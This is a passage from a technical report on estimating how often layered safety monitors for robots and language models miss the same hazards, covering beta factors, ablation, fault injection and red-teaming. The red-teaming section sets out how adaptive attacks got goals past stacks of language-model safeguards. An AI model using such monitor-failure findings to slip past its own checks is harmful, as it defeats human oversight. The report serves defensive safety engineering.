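| Haiku and Sonnet | 43 | 10.0 | 70% |
| Opus and Sonnet | 49 | 10.0 | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 6 | 0.8 | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6 | 0.8 | 72% |
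| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 5 | 1.4 | 55% |
| Rules and Haiku | 9 | 7.9 | 2% |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1.1 | 14% |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 7.9 | No positive value |
| Rules and Sonnet | 10 | 12.7 | No positive value |

Haiku and Opus have the lowest beta of any pair of judges, but it is far above the 0.5% to 5% that Annex D allows for logic. It is also more than double the highest value SINTEF suggested from its field data, 20% for fire dampers.

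The rules and Opus had fewer joint misses than expected, so c is slightly negative. A shared event can't have a negative probability, so the natural estimate of beta is zero. But that estimate rests on seven joint misses, and if the true odds ratio were 1.79, the top of its 90% interval, beta would be about 9%. So even for this pair, the data don't justify a hardware beta of 5%.

When two safeguards have the same miss rate p, beta and phi are closely related:

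β = φ / [1 − p(1 − φ)].

For small miss rates, the denominator is close to 1 and beta is only slightly larger than phi, so published correlations are easy to convert to beta. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured an average phi of 0.39 for the nine language-model judges for which Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated a beta of 46%. At the same assumed miss rate of 10%, that phi gives a beta of 42%. Ghanem and Al-Bander's figure is slightly higher because they started from the rounded figure of two effective votes.

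A beta calculated this way doesn't show that a shared event exists. The formula gives 31% even for the earlier kitchen example, where the safeguards' failures overlapped only because some demands were hard for both.

### Three or more safeguards

Measurements on pairs can't determine how often three or more safeguards all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this with an example that needs only four equally likely cases. Here it is for three safeguards, X, Y and Z:

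| Demand | First stack: missed by | Second stack: missed by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | X, Y and Z |
| 2 | X and Y | X |
| 3 | X and Z | Y |
| 4 | Y and Z | Z |

In both stacks, each safeguard misses two of the four demands, and each pair misses one together. Independence predicts the same overlap, so phi is zero for every pair. But all three safeguards miss together on 25% of demands in the second stack and never in the first. If the three were fully independent, they would all miss together on 12.5% of demands.

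The uncertainty is large at realistic miss rates too. Suppose three kitchen safeguards each miss 5% of demands, and each pair jointly misses 1.69%. The rate at which all three miss could then be anywhere from zero to 1.69%. At 100 hazardous demands a year, all three could miss together anywhere from never to about once every seven months.

Chen measured the effect on language models solving mathematics problems. In the main test, 67 models from 21 providers attempted 330 competition problems, and every model got the same 17 (5.2%) wrong. Chen then estimated the correlation between every pair of models and fitted a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model that builds a joint distribution from pairwise correlations. The copula predicted that all the models would fail on 2.3% of the problems, less than half the observed rate.

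A simpler version of the prediction, which used one average correlation, matched the observed rate for two models but was 2.5 times too low for all 67. Chen attributes the underestimate to a small group of problems that every model fails. These problems barely affect the correlation between any two models, but they account for most of the cases in which a large group fails together.

The size of the gap is uncertain because there are only 17 such problems. The 95% confidence interval for the observed rate is 3.0% to 8.1%, which is above the prediction, but a few mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the gap. The 5.2% rate is also a poor guide to what AI can now do in mathematics, because Chen left out model versions that reason at length before answering.

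The copula needs the correlation between the underlying scores that lead to right or wrong answers. Phi is the wrong input for this kind of prediction because it measures the correlation between the answers themselves, which is usually lower. When Chen used phi in the simpler model, the predicted rate was only 0.16%, which made the gap look 32-fold. A robot team that made the same mistake would greatly underestimate how often a large stack fails.

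The answer format also mattered. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that all 52 models missed. When 18 models answered 79 of those questions in their own words, all 18 missed the same ten. With four options, a few models out of dozens will probably guess correctly even if none knows the answer. A robot safeguard has only two options, but it doesn't normally guess. If it fails to recognise a hazard, it lets the action continue, so adding more safeguards doesn't make it more likely that one will catch the hazard by luck.

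Kohli's judges had a similar problem. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independence predicted fewer than one. Kohli summarises the overlap as a number of effective votes,

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average phi between pairs. With nine judges and a phi of 0.39, this gives 2.2. It is a useful warning about majority votes, but a redundant stack doesn't vote, and an average of pairwise correlations can't give its joint miss rate. Despite the similar names, effective votes are therefore not interchangeable with Yang's equivalent layers.

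The joint miss rate of a stack of more than two safeguards has to be counted directly, because pairwise correlations don't determine it. In Yang's data, all four judges missed the same 19 dangerous actions when review counted as a miss. Adding the rules reduced that to two, though a count that small leaves a wide margin of error.

### A per-case log for a robot

None of these results comes from robots. Yang's judges read commands, Chen's models solved mathematics problems and Kohli's models compared sentences. A scene monitor that watches a moving arm and a plan checker could fail together more often than two text judges do, or much less often. The same methods can be used for robots, but a robot team would need to collect its own failure counts.

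Some robotics studies already contain much of the data needed for such a count. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, 2026) tested three vision-language models on video and motion data from three robot case studies. Cross-tabulating the models' misses on the same unsafe situations would give the phi and per-demand beta for each pair of models, and the number of situations that all three missed.

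*WAtcher* (2026) compares safety monitors for robot arms on the same 400 randomised trials. Combining a learned monitor with a geometric check left 36 hazardous trials, the fewest of the arrangements compared at the same rate of rejected actions. But each monitor could intervene during a trial and change what happened next. If one monitor stops the arm early, a hazard that another monitor misses later may never arise. The final totals therefore show how each arrangement performed, but they can't be used to fill in the four counts.

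The log should have one row for each hazardous demand, with every safeguard's decision on it. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* gives a close example from self-driving cars.

 The 2026 paper compares a camera detector with a lidar detector, which senses distance with laser pulses, one object at a time. It then looks for attributes of the objects that explain where the two disagree. For the kitchen, a row might look like this:

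| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Demand | Plastic tray moving towards a hot ring, second attempt |
| Conditions | Steam, overhead light, tray partly hidden by a pan |
| Source of the hazard | Accident report, not the list used to write A's prompt |
| Correct verdict | Stop |
| A's verdict | Allow |
| B's verdict | Ask a person, 0.4 seconds before contact |
| What the arm did | Kept moving |
| Time the arm needs to stop | 0.6 seconds |
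| Software and inputs | Exact model versions, prompts and camera images |

A test drawn from A's own hazard list would leave out any hazard the list omits. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for AI systems that write and check software, recommends including flaws from an independent source, along with matched cases without flaws. It also recommends reporting results separately for each class of fault, since two systems can be independent on one class and correlated on another. For example, A and B might fail independently on vague instructions but together on anything hidden by steam.

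A correct alarm can still be a miss if it comes too late. In the example, B raised its alarm 0.4 seconds before contact, but the arm needed 0.6 seconds to stop. *RESCUE* (2026) examined such cases in 1,562 episodes with robots controlled by vision-language-action models. Some monitors that scored well on detection and timing still did more harm than good once the analysis included false alarms and the drawbacks of intervening. Whether an alarm could help also depended on what the robot did in response.

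The team should record the exact model version, because Yang requested Claude Opus 5 but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, only the version field showed the switch. The older model handled 79% of the dangerous actions in the cloud set but 32% of those in the set used to tune the rules, so Yang could have mistaken a difference between versions for a difference between hazards. The team should also run some demands more than once, because *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found a correlation of 0.62 between two runs of the same attack on a language model with no safeguards.

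The team can't calculate phi, the odds ratio or beta from an ordinary operating log, because A acts before B. When A rejects a plan, the arm never moves, and B has nothing to judge. From the log, the team can count how many of A's misses B caught and calculate the joint miss rate, but it can't tell how B would have done on the demands that A stopped. To find out, it would have to stage the rejected plans safely, for example by letting the arm carry the tray over a cold ring with its warning light switched on.

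## What does switching off one safeguard at a time reveal?

Layer ablation means testing a stack of safeguards with one or more switched off, then comparing the results. Researchers usually do this to show that each part of a system is useful. It can also show how often safeguards miss the same hazards, if the team tests enough combinations on the same cases.

Suppose a team tries four arrangements on the same 1,000 hazardous demands in the kitchen:

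| Safeguards switched on | Demands that end in harm |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| A only | 50 |
| B only | 50 |
| A and B | 10 |

Both safeguards missed ten demands. A missed another 40 that B caught, B missed 40 that A caught, and both caught the remaining 910. If r is the harm rate under each arrangement, then

only A misses = r_A − r_AB

only B misses = r_B − r_AB

both catch = r_none − r_A − r_B + r_AB.

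The four harm rates therefore give the same counts as a log of every verdict, so the team can calculate phi from them. The subtraction works only if the cases stay the same and each safeguard either stops an action or leaves it unchanged. A negative count means that one of these conditions failed, or that the rates came from separate runs that differed by chance.

### A sound ablation

The team should save each scenario completely, including the robot's plan, the camera images and the positions of objects. Saving only the instruction isn't enough, because the language model may write a different plan each time.

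A lab can work out what every combination of safeguards would have stopped from a single pass. It sets the safeguards to record their verdicts and the time of each, but disconnects their stop signals from the motors, so the arm completes the action in simulation or over a cold stove ring. A computer then uses the records to calculate the result for each combination. Three safeguards have eight combinations and ten have 1,024, so this saves a great deal of testing.

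Letting the action continue also exposes B to the situation where it is most needed, when A has missed a hazard and the arm keeps moving.

A second test should reconnect the stop signals and let the robot replan. This measures the harm rate of the working system, which can differ from the joint miss rate in the recordings. Both tests also need harmless cases, since safeguards that always stop the robot would otherwise look perfect.

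### Why a large contribution doesn't show independence

Ablation studies often report a safeguard's marginal contribution, which is the increase in harm when it alone is switched off. For B in a two-safeguard stack, this equals A's miss rate minus the joint miss rate. It depends heavily on how bad A is, as two invented pairs show:

| | Accurate pair | Inaccurate pair |
|---|---|---|
| A's miss rate | 5% | 40% |
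| B's miss rate | 5% | 20% |
| Joint miss rate | 0.25% | 16% |
| Joint rate expected if independent | 0.25% | 8% |
| B's marginal contribution | 4.75 points | 24 points |

B contributes five times as much in the inaccurate pair because the other safeguard is weak and leaves more for B to catch. This happens even though that pair's misses overlap strongly (phi is 0.41).

A contribution of zero can mislead as well. If the stack contains safeguard A and an exact copy of it, switching off just one of them doesn't change the harm rate. Someone who tested only single removals might conclude that both were useless and remove them together. Testing every combination would reveal the mistake, because the harm rate would jump when both were off.

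### When a rejection changes the plan

Many robot safeguards stop an action and send the plan back, and the robot then tries something else. As with WAtcher's monitors, this changes the cases that reach later safeguards.

Suppose A misses five of 100 dangerous plans, and B misses one of those five. A rejects the other 95, so the robot rewrites them. Four of the new plans are dangerous in a way that A doesn't recognise. B now has to check nine dangerous plans, and if it misses two of the new ones, three plans end in harm. The harm rate is 3%, although only 1% of the original plans got past both safeguards. The 3% rate matters for the safety of people in the kitchen, but using it to calculate phi would exaggerate how much the two safeguards' misses overlap.

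*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a safeguard with two checks, one of which changes, by design, the situations the other later faces. The first check blocks actions that would be dangerous in the current scene, such as turning on a microwave with a fork inside. The second reviews recent actions and, if the robot has left a stove on for too long, inserts a step to turn it off before the robot resumes its original plan. A plastic tray placed on the stove after that may be harmless. Switching off the second check would therefore give the first more hazards to catch, without changing how well it recognises them. Both checks also rely on the same vision-language model, so an object that the model misidentifies could cause both to fail.

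### A warehouse robot with every combination tested

*CT-SAFR* (Temel, 2026) tested every combination of three checks on a simulated warehouse robot. A small language model directed the robot and wrote out its reasoning before choosing an action. The structure check looks for circular or unsupported reasoning. The physical check applies fixed rules, such as staying at least 1.5 metres from an active worker. The consistency check has the model reason through the task five more times and selects the most common action.

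The table shows the share of outputs that were unsafe under each arrangement. The last column shows the share we would expect if the checks missed unsafe outputs independently.

| Checks switched on | Unsafe outputs | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | – |
| Structure | 14.5% | – |
| Physical | 9.3% | – |
| Consistency | 11.2% | – |
| Structure and physical | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| Structure and consistency | 9.2% | 8.9% |
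| Physical and consistency | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| All three | 2.4% | 4.5% |

The expected values come from the share of unsafe outputs each check lets through, which is its unsafe rate divided by the 18.3% baseline. The structure check lets through 79%, the physical check 51% and the consistency check 61%. Multiplying these gives 25%, so the expected unsafe rate with all three checks on is 25% of 18.3%, or about 4.5%.

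The observed 2.4% is only about half of that, which seems to show that the checks tend to miss different outputs. But the structure and physical checks together left 12.7% of outputs unsafe, more than the 9.3% left by the physical check alone. This is impossible if the cases are fixed and each check can only veto, because adding a veto can't let more outputs through. The subtraction formula gives −3.4% for the outputs that only the physical check missed.

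Correcting the 12.7% alone wouldn't make the table consistent. Adding the structure check to the consistency check reduced unsafe outputs by 2.0 percentage points (from 11.2% to 9.2%), but adding it when the physical check was also on reduced them by 3.4 points (from 5.8% to 2.4%). If the cases were the same in every run and each check could only block outputs, the structure check couldn't remove more unsafe outputs with the physical check on than with it off.

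Chance could explain part of this. Temel doesn't give the number of outputs behind each rate, but if each arrangement had a separate run of 500 outputs, the gap between 12.7% and 9.3% would be about 1.7 standard errors. The checks also do more than veto actions. When the structure check fails, the model regenerates its reasoning, up to three times. The physical check halts the robot, and the consistency check can substitute a different action or make the robot move more cautiously. The published procedure doesn't repeat the physical check after a substitution, so the robot could carry out an action that never went through that check.

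The table therefore can't give a correlation between the checks. An analyst who looked only at the physical and consistency checks would calculate a phi of 0.02 and might report that they fail independently. But the same calculation for the structure and physical checks produces a negative number of cases, so neither result can be trusted.

The results agree with Yang's study of software agents that a safeguard's own miss rate is a poor guide to what it adds to the others. The physical check was the best on its own, lowering the rate of unsafe outputs by 9.0 points, but removing the consistency check from the full system raised the rate the most, by 10.3 points. A fourth part of the system, a display for a human operator, contributed nothing by this measure, although Temel credits operator review with 15% of the issues detected.

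Two other headline figures are also weak evidence about overlap. The system's 96.4% detection rate is a weighted average of each part's rate on its own category of problem, so it doesn't measure whether one check catches what another misses. The 4.6% false-alarm rate combines the separate rates of 1.2%, 0.3% and 3.1% as if false alarms were independent. For pure vetoes, the true rate could be as low as 3.1% if the same harmless outputs set off several checks.

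### SafeMind and LabGuard

*SafeMind* (2025) added three safety modules to a planning system in a fixed order. GPT-4o wrote plans from an instruction and a generated image, and another language model judged whether they were safe. No robot moved. The task module finds safety rules relevant to the instruction, the plan module finds rules relevant to the plan and the scene, and the action module checks the final list of actions. The table gives the percentage of cases handled safely:

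| Modules switched on | Dangerous instruction | Danger in the scene | Steps in a risky order | Explicit safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 37.2% | 54.5% | 77.6% |
| Task | 42.4% | 56.1% | 72.6% | 77.8% |
| Task and plan | 56.9% | 72.6% | 76.4% | 78.5% |
| Task, plan and action | 58.1% | 72.8% | 78.5% | 92.5% |

The action module improved safety by only 1.2 points on dangerous instructions, but it was added last. It might have helped far more on its own, because the other modules may already have handled many of the cases it could have caught. Without testing it alone, we can't tell whether it catches the same cases as the others or is poor at recognising dangerous instructions. It did raise the safety rate by 14 points on explicit safety rules, many of which set a time limit that the other two modules are poorly suited to checking.

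The task and plan modules don't give verdicts, so they have no misses to correlate. They pass safety rules to the planner, and both draw those rules from one knowledge base using the same search method. In a separate test in *SafeMind*, the full system handled 58.6% of dangerous instructions safely with 300 rules derived from such instructions, but 32.4% with 300 rules derived only from tasks about the order of steps. A gap in the knowledge base can weaken both modules at once, which the module ablation alone wouldn't reveal.

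In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested a system that turns written laboratory rules into checks on a robot's actions. They tested each of its four modules alone and then all four together. In simulation, a weakly trained robot attempted a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, with 30 episodes for each setup. The robot averaged 2.8 safety violations per episode with no modules, 0.9 with only a filter on its movements, and 0.6 with all four modules. With each of the other three modules alone, it averaged between 1.5 and 2.5.

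If each module removed its share of violations independently, about 0.3 violations per episode would remain with all four on. The observed 0.6 is only weak evidence that the modules overlap, because one episode can contain several violations and an intervention changes what the arm does next. Pairs of modules were not tested, so the results can't show which ones overlap.

The scoring is uncertain too. Yang and colleagues describe the scorer as independent of the safety layer, but they write in an appendix that it replays each episode through a checker built from compiled monitors. LabGuard also checks actions with compiled monitors. If the scorer and the safety layer use the same rules, the scorer won't count hazards that those rules omit.

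LabGuard's other test used fixed cases and is more informative about joint misses. It replayed 70 unsafe laboratory scenarios through several versions of the checks, each produced by a different method of translating the written rules. Every version, including the one built from human-labelled rules, missed the same 16 scenarios, so running them all together would still miss 23%. LabGuard had no type of check for some hazards, such as heat-releasing chemical reactions. RoboGuard's incorrect specifications caused a similar problem, although there the rule language was adequate and the model wrote the wrong rule.

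### Two complementary detectors on a real robot

Sentinel (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*) is an early example of robot monitors designed to catch different failures. It was built for robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations. A consistency detector compares the robot's successive predictions of its own movements and raises a warning if, for example, the robot keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. A vision-language model checks the video for other failures, such as the robot stalling or consistently doing the wrong thing.

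On a real robot that pushed a chair, the researchers examined ten failed attempts and ten successful ones:

| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency detector | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 seconds |
| Vision-language model | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 seconds |
| Either one | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 seconds |

Because a warning from either detector counts as a detection, these results show how the two detectors overlap on the failed attempts. Both detectors caught seven, the vision-language model alone caught two, the consistency detector alone caught one, and no attempt was missed by both. This evidence comes from a real robot, but it covers only ten failed attempts. If the detectors' misses were independent, the consistency detector's two misses and the vision-language model's one would fall on different attempts 80% of the time.

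The simulations give stronger evidence that the detectors complement each other. When the robot behaved erratically while closing a box, the consistency detector caught 99% of failures and the vision-language model caught 77%. In tests where the robot mostly failed in a consistent way, the consistency detector caught only 44%, but the two together caught 93%. Cases that were hard for one detector were therefore often easier for the other, as Littlewood and Miller's model requires for a low joint miss rate.

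Combining the two detectors also raised the false-alarm rate on the box task, from 6% and 9% separately to 13% when either could raise an alarm. Detection speed would be a bigger problem in the kitchen. Sentinel's vision-language model took an average of 14 seconds to respond, which would be too late for a tray about to touch a hot ring. Agia and colleagues intended the model for failures that don't need an immediate response, and Sentinel is designed to detect failure to complete a task, not danger specifically.

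Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, repeats these results and warns that the two types of failure may not cover everything that can go wrong. Other projects, such as RoboSafe and WAtcher, also pair different methods. A team could measure the overlap in such a pair by following Sentinel's chair test with many more attempts.

### Three quantities in red-teaming

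Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. It complicates ablation because an attacker can adapt to whichever safeguards are switched on. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that are easy to confuse. In the kitchen, they would be:

- **Weakness to the same goals.** Testers try to get a harmful goal past A, then separately try to get it past B with different requests. The result shows whether both safeguards are vulnerable to that goal.
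- **Failure on the same input.** A and B judge the same request. The result shows how often both miss it.
- **Failure of the assembled stack.** Testers target the complete system. The result shows how often they succeed against everything at once.

The formula that links phi to the joint miss rate applies only when failures are compared on the same input. A and B might both be vulnerable to the same goal but miss different requests, each of which the other would have caught.

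Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three for seven safeguards around a language model, using 100 harmful goals. The study involved no robots. Their most useful control was repeating the attack with no safeguards. Phi between runs averaged 0.62 over three pairs (0.66, 0.64 and 0.56), because some goals were easier to achieve than others and the same ones tended to succeed each time.

This gives a baseline for weakness to the same goals. One safeguard, a model that screens requests and responses, stopped almost everything. For the 15 pairs that excluded it, phi ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. None of these values was clearly higher than those from repeated attacks without safeguards. Only five pairs exceeded 0.62, by at most 0.026, while the three baseline values differed by as much as 0.094. After the researchers accounted for how often each goal succeeded without safeguards, the average phi for the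 15 pairs fell from 0.59 to 0.17.

These results show that a phi of 0.6 from separate attacks could arise even if neither safeguard did anything. They don't show that the safeguards are independent. A robot team would need to run its red-team tests several times with the safeguards off before interpreting such a correlation, and two runs may not be enough. On a second language model, the first two runs gave a baseline of 0.50, and no pair exceeded it. A third run lowered the average baseline to 0.30, and eight pairs then exceeded it.

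The control matters less when safeguards judge a fixed list of dangerous actions, as the AI judges in Yang's study did, because differences between attack runs can't affect the safeguards' overlap.

Tests on the same input need a comparison with the unprotected model. Two of the seven safeguards blocked none of 800 shared requests, so the language model gave the same responses with either one switched on. The two safeguards had a phi of 1.00 with each other, but each also had a phi of 1.00 with the unprotected model. The correlation therefore reflected which requests the model would have answered harmfully without a safeguard, not any similarity between the safeguards. Without the comparison, it could be mistaken for a severe common-cause failure.

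A safeguard can also block many requests but prevent little harm. On the second language model, one safeguard blocked 514 of the 800 requests, yet its outcomes still had a phi of 0.97 with those of the unprotected model, because most of the requests it blocked would have failed anyway. In the kitchen, stopping the robot from attempting something it can't do shouldn't count as preventing harm. The team should use the run without safeguards to identify the hazardous demands and count misses only on those.

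The assembled stack did worse than the separate tests suggested. For the six safeguards other than the screening model, the success rates of separate attacks ranged from 65% to 75%:

| Estimate for the six-safeguard stack | Goals that succeed |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the six separate rates | 14% |
| Counting goals that succeeded against every safeguard separately | 47% |
| Attacking the assembled stack | 57% |

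Multiplying the rates, which assumes independence, underestimates the risk fourfold. Counting the overlap gives a much closer estimate but still underestimates the risk. Neither calculation reproduces the result of running all six together, because separate attacks use different requests and some safeguards alter the input or the response. The full stack of seven let through 2%, but the screening model let through 3% by itself, so it provided nearly all of the protection.

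False alarms also increased when the safeguards operated together. Tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless requests between them, but the assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Temel's checks also change what the robot does, so their calculated false-alarm rate of 4.6% could be too low.

Finally, the results depended on the attacker. The screening model let through 3% of goals under one automated attack and 19% under another, even though the second made far fewer attempts. A joint miss rate from red-teaming therefore applies only to the kind of attacker in the test. A kitchen team should report it separately from the rate for ordinary accidents, where nobody is searching for a request that gets past both A and B.

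## What does fault injection reveal about shared causes?

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault, such as a blurred camera image, to see which components fail. Layer ablation can show how much two safeguards' misses overlap, and fault injection can trace part of that overlap to a fixable cause.

The method splits the joint miss rate by cause:

joint miss rate = f₁J₁ + f₂J₂ + … + fₙJₙ + R.

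Each f is the share of hazardous demands on which a particular condition is present, and the matching J is the joint miss rate on those demands. One of the listed conditions is "no fault", because safeguards also miss together when everything is working. R covers unlisted causes. Every demand must fall under exactly one condition, so the combination of steam and dim light needs its own entry.

Injecting the same fault into a few hundred demands lets a team measure J but not f, because the team chose how often the fault occurred.

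### A test plan for the kitchen

The team first needs a list of what A, B and C share. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a safety design for self-driving cars, represents the software as a graph whose arrows show where information flows and faults can spread. In the kitchen, the camera would have an arrow to B and a path to A through the perception model that names the objects. Any part with arrows leading to two or more safeguards, directly or through other parts, is a candidate for fault injection.

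However, their definition of independence is too loose for this purpose. They count two functions as independent if neither feeds into the other, so a lane detector and an obstacle detector qualify even though both read the same sensors.

A plan for the kitchen might look like this, assuming that A and B run on one processor and that C takes its speed limits from the robot's map:

| Shared resource | Safeguards affected | Fault to inject | Severities |
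|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | B, and A through the object names | Smear on the lens | A tenth, a third or all of the view |
| Object labels | A, and B if it receives them | Call the plastic tray metal | One object, or everything made of plastic |
| Map | A and C | Move the hot ring or a slow zone | 2, 10 or 30 centimetres |
| Clock | B and C | Delay the camera images and speed readings | 0.1, 0.5 or 2 seconds |
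| Processor | A and B | Flip bits, slow it down or cut its power | One wrong bit up to a full crash |
| Safety specification | All three | Delete a hazard or raise a speed limit | One hazard, or a whole category |
| Model version | A and B, if they share a base model | Swap in a more compressed version | Light or heavy compression |

The team disconnects the stop signals, replays the same saved demands with and without each fault, and logs every verdict. The demands should include fast arm swings as well as trays on hot rings, since C can't do anything about the trays.

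The team has to inject each fault before the signal splits. A real smear on the camera changes both B's images and the text that reaches A. If the team blurs only B's copy of the image, A will keep working and the test will miss the camera as a shared cause of failure.

The same problem arises when a test corrupts only one of a robot's two cameras, because the other would look like a better backup than it is. The LIBERO-Plus benchmark corrupts only one, whereas *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) corrupts both because a change in lighting reaches both.

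Teams can reuse existing fault routines instead of writing them all from scratch. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides 94 routines that corrupt camera, lidar and radar data, with up to four severities each. The faults include cracked lenses, fog, misalignment, lost data and combinations such as a cracked lens with condensation. The software labels each corrupted frame with its fault and severity, which would let a team match misses to causes. But it handles each sensor separately, and many of the severity levels are set by rules of thumb, so "severe" fog on the camera may not match "severe" fog on the lidar.

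### A smeared lens, worked through

The figures in this example are illustrative. The team replays 200 hazardous demands that A and B could both catch, under three conditions:

| Lens | A misses | B misses | Both miss | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1% |
| Light smear | 14 | 20 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Heavy smear | 70 | 110 | 60 | 30% |

Under a heavy smear, A misses 35% of demands and B misses 55%. Multiplying these rates gives 19%, well below the observed joint miss rate of 30%, so the team needs both verdicts on every demand even after it has isolated the cause.

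Suppose a light smear is present on 5% of hazardous demands and a heavy smear on 1%. The heavy smear then contributes 1% × 30%, or 0.3 percentage points, to the joint miss rate. But the 1% is a guess, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction:

| Demands with a heavy smear | Joint misses from heavy smears | Joint miss rate, all three conditions | Heavy smear's share |
|---|---|---|---|
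| 0.2% | 0.06% | 1.13% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.30% | 1.37% | 22% |
| 5% | 1.50% | 2.53% | 59% |

At 100 hazardous demands a year, heavy smears cause between one joint miss every 17 years and one every eight months. A lens wiper is probably the best safety improvement available if the true rate is near the high end, but it would barely matter if the rate is near the low end.

More injection tests wouldn't settle this. With 60 joint misses in 200 trials, the 95% confidence interval for J is about 24% to 37%, while f is uncertain by a factor of 25. The team would learn more by having the robot photograph a fixed test card every hour and counting how often the picture is smeared.

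That count gives the share of working time with a smear, which can differ from f. If a fault is present for a share t of working time, and hazardous demands are m times as frequent while it lasts, then

f = mt / (1 − t + mt).

A boiling pan steams up the lens and is also a hazard. If the lens is heavily smeared for 0.2% of working time but hazardous demands are five times as frequent during that time, f is about 1%.

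Some faults may occur just when the danger does. The vision-language monitors that Farooq tested rarely recognised a situation once it had become unsafe, although several often gave warnings beforehand. One suggested explanation is that collisions come with rapid camera motion, blur or a blocked view. If so, a camera whose image is clear 99% of the time could still be blurred on a large share of the occasions when the monitor is needed.

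### Corrupted cameras

Most published fault-injection experiments on robots put faults in the model that drives the robot, not in its safeguards. None of the results below shows how often two safeguards missed the same hazard.

Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, corrupted the images reaching two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and SmolVLA. The table shows how often each completed its task in simulation:

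| Fault in the image | π0.5 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 43% |
| Random noise | 87% | 13% |
| Water drops | 68% | 11% |
| Black square in the centre | 65% | 16% |
| Black lines over a fifth of the image | 62% | 1% |
| Black lines over half the image | 2% | 0% |

Lines over half the image disabled both models, so a fault like this is a plausible common cause. Noise badly affected only SmolVLA. Two safeguards built on these models might therefore fail together under the lines but not under the noise. However, the models were tested on completing tasks, which is a different job from spotting hazards.

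Severity matters as much as the type of fault. In *StableVLA* (2026), the heaviest noise cut the success rate on one set of simulated tasks from 72% to 9%, while noise two levels lighter left it at 71%. On another set of tasks, the heaviest noise cut the success rate only from 96% to 83%. Testing one severity on one kind of task could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of J.

A camera fault can also create the hazard. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared a camera that goes black with one that keeps sending an old image, using 150 simulated episodes for each condition. When the camera overlooking the scene froze at the start, π0.5 drove at least one joint past its speed limit in 85% of episodes, compared with none when the camera worked or went black.

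A frozen camera could defeat two of the kitchen's safeguards. A approves the plan before the arm moves, and B receives a frozen image of a safe worktop, so only C is left to limit the speed. If the arm almost never moves too fast for other reasons, f for this hazard is close to 100%, however rarely the camera freezes. The freezes also increase the yearly number of hazardous demands. Suh and colleagues didn't test any safeguards, so this is a prediction for the kitchen team to check.

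Information from outside the camera can expose a frozen image. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard that compares the camera image with the robot's joint positions and recent commands. If the joints move but the image doesn't change, something is wrong. In simulation, the safeguard brought the robot to a safe stop in every trial with frozen images. When a pattern covered part of the view, it raised task success from 49% to 90%.

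These tests come closer to measuring joint failure, because the driving model and its safeguard faced the same fault. But they involved only one safeguard, and its designers built it for the four kinds of disturbance they then tested. The safeguard also uses image timestamps as evidence, so it would need a test with a faulty clock.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) tests two failure detectors, partly on LIBERO-Plus, and finds that they catch different kinds of failure. Its main results combine performance across all alarm thresholds into one score, which can't show how many failures both detectors missed at the threshold a robot would use.

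### Several faults at once

Steam and a dirty lens can occur together, and their combined effect is not simply the sum of their separate effects. In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) ran two driving models, π0.5 and OpenVLA, through 2,500 simulated episodes each. They tested six visual faults separately and in 17 combinations. They then trained a model to estimate how much removing a fault would reduce the chance of failing the task.

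For several pairs of faults, the estimated benefit to OpenVLA of removing both was far greater than the sum of the benefits of removing each alone. We would expect this when either fault is enough to cause failure. OpenVLA failed 85% of the time with altered lighting alone and 84% with blur alone, so correcting one does little while the other remains.

The kitchen team could make the same mistake with B. If the team cleans the lens while steam still hides the tray, B will keep missing the tray, and the team may conclude the lens wasn't a problem. Sobolewski and colleagues tested only the driving models, but their results are a good reason to give common combinations of faults their own rows in the test plan.

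### Faults in the processor

A and B could also fail because the processor they share makes an error. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in a graphics processor's calculations while it ran six small language models. They ran each model 4,000 times and flipped one to eight bits each time.

On average, 21.7% of runs with one flipped bit and 85.6% of runs with eight ended in a crash or a changed output. Crashes were more common than silent errors, in which the model finishes normally but with changed output. Any changed word counted as a silent error, so many silent errors might not alter a safeguard's verdict.

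The position of the flipped bit made a large difference. In one case, a single flip turned about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. Flipping the bit with the greatest effect on a number's size caused silent errors in up to 24% of runs, compared with under 1% for the least significant bits.

The models ran separately, so the experiment didn't measure joint failure. The percentages also apply only once a bit has flipped, so they are not estimates of how often a kitchen robot's processor will fail.

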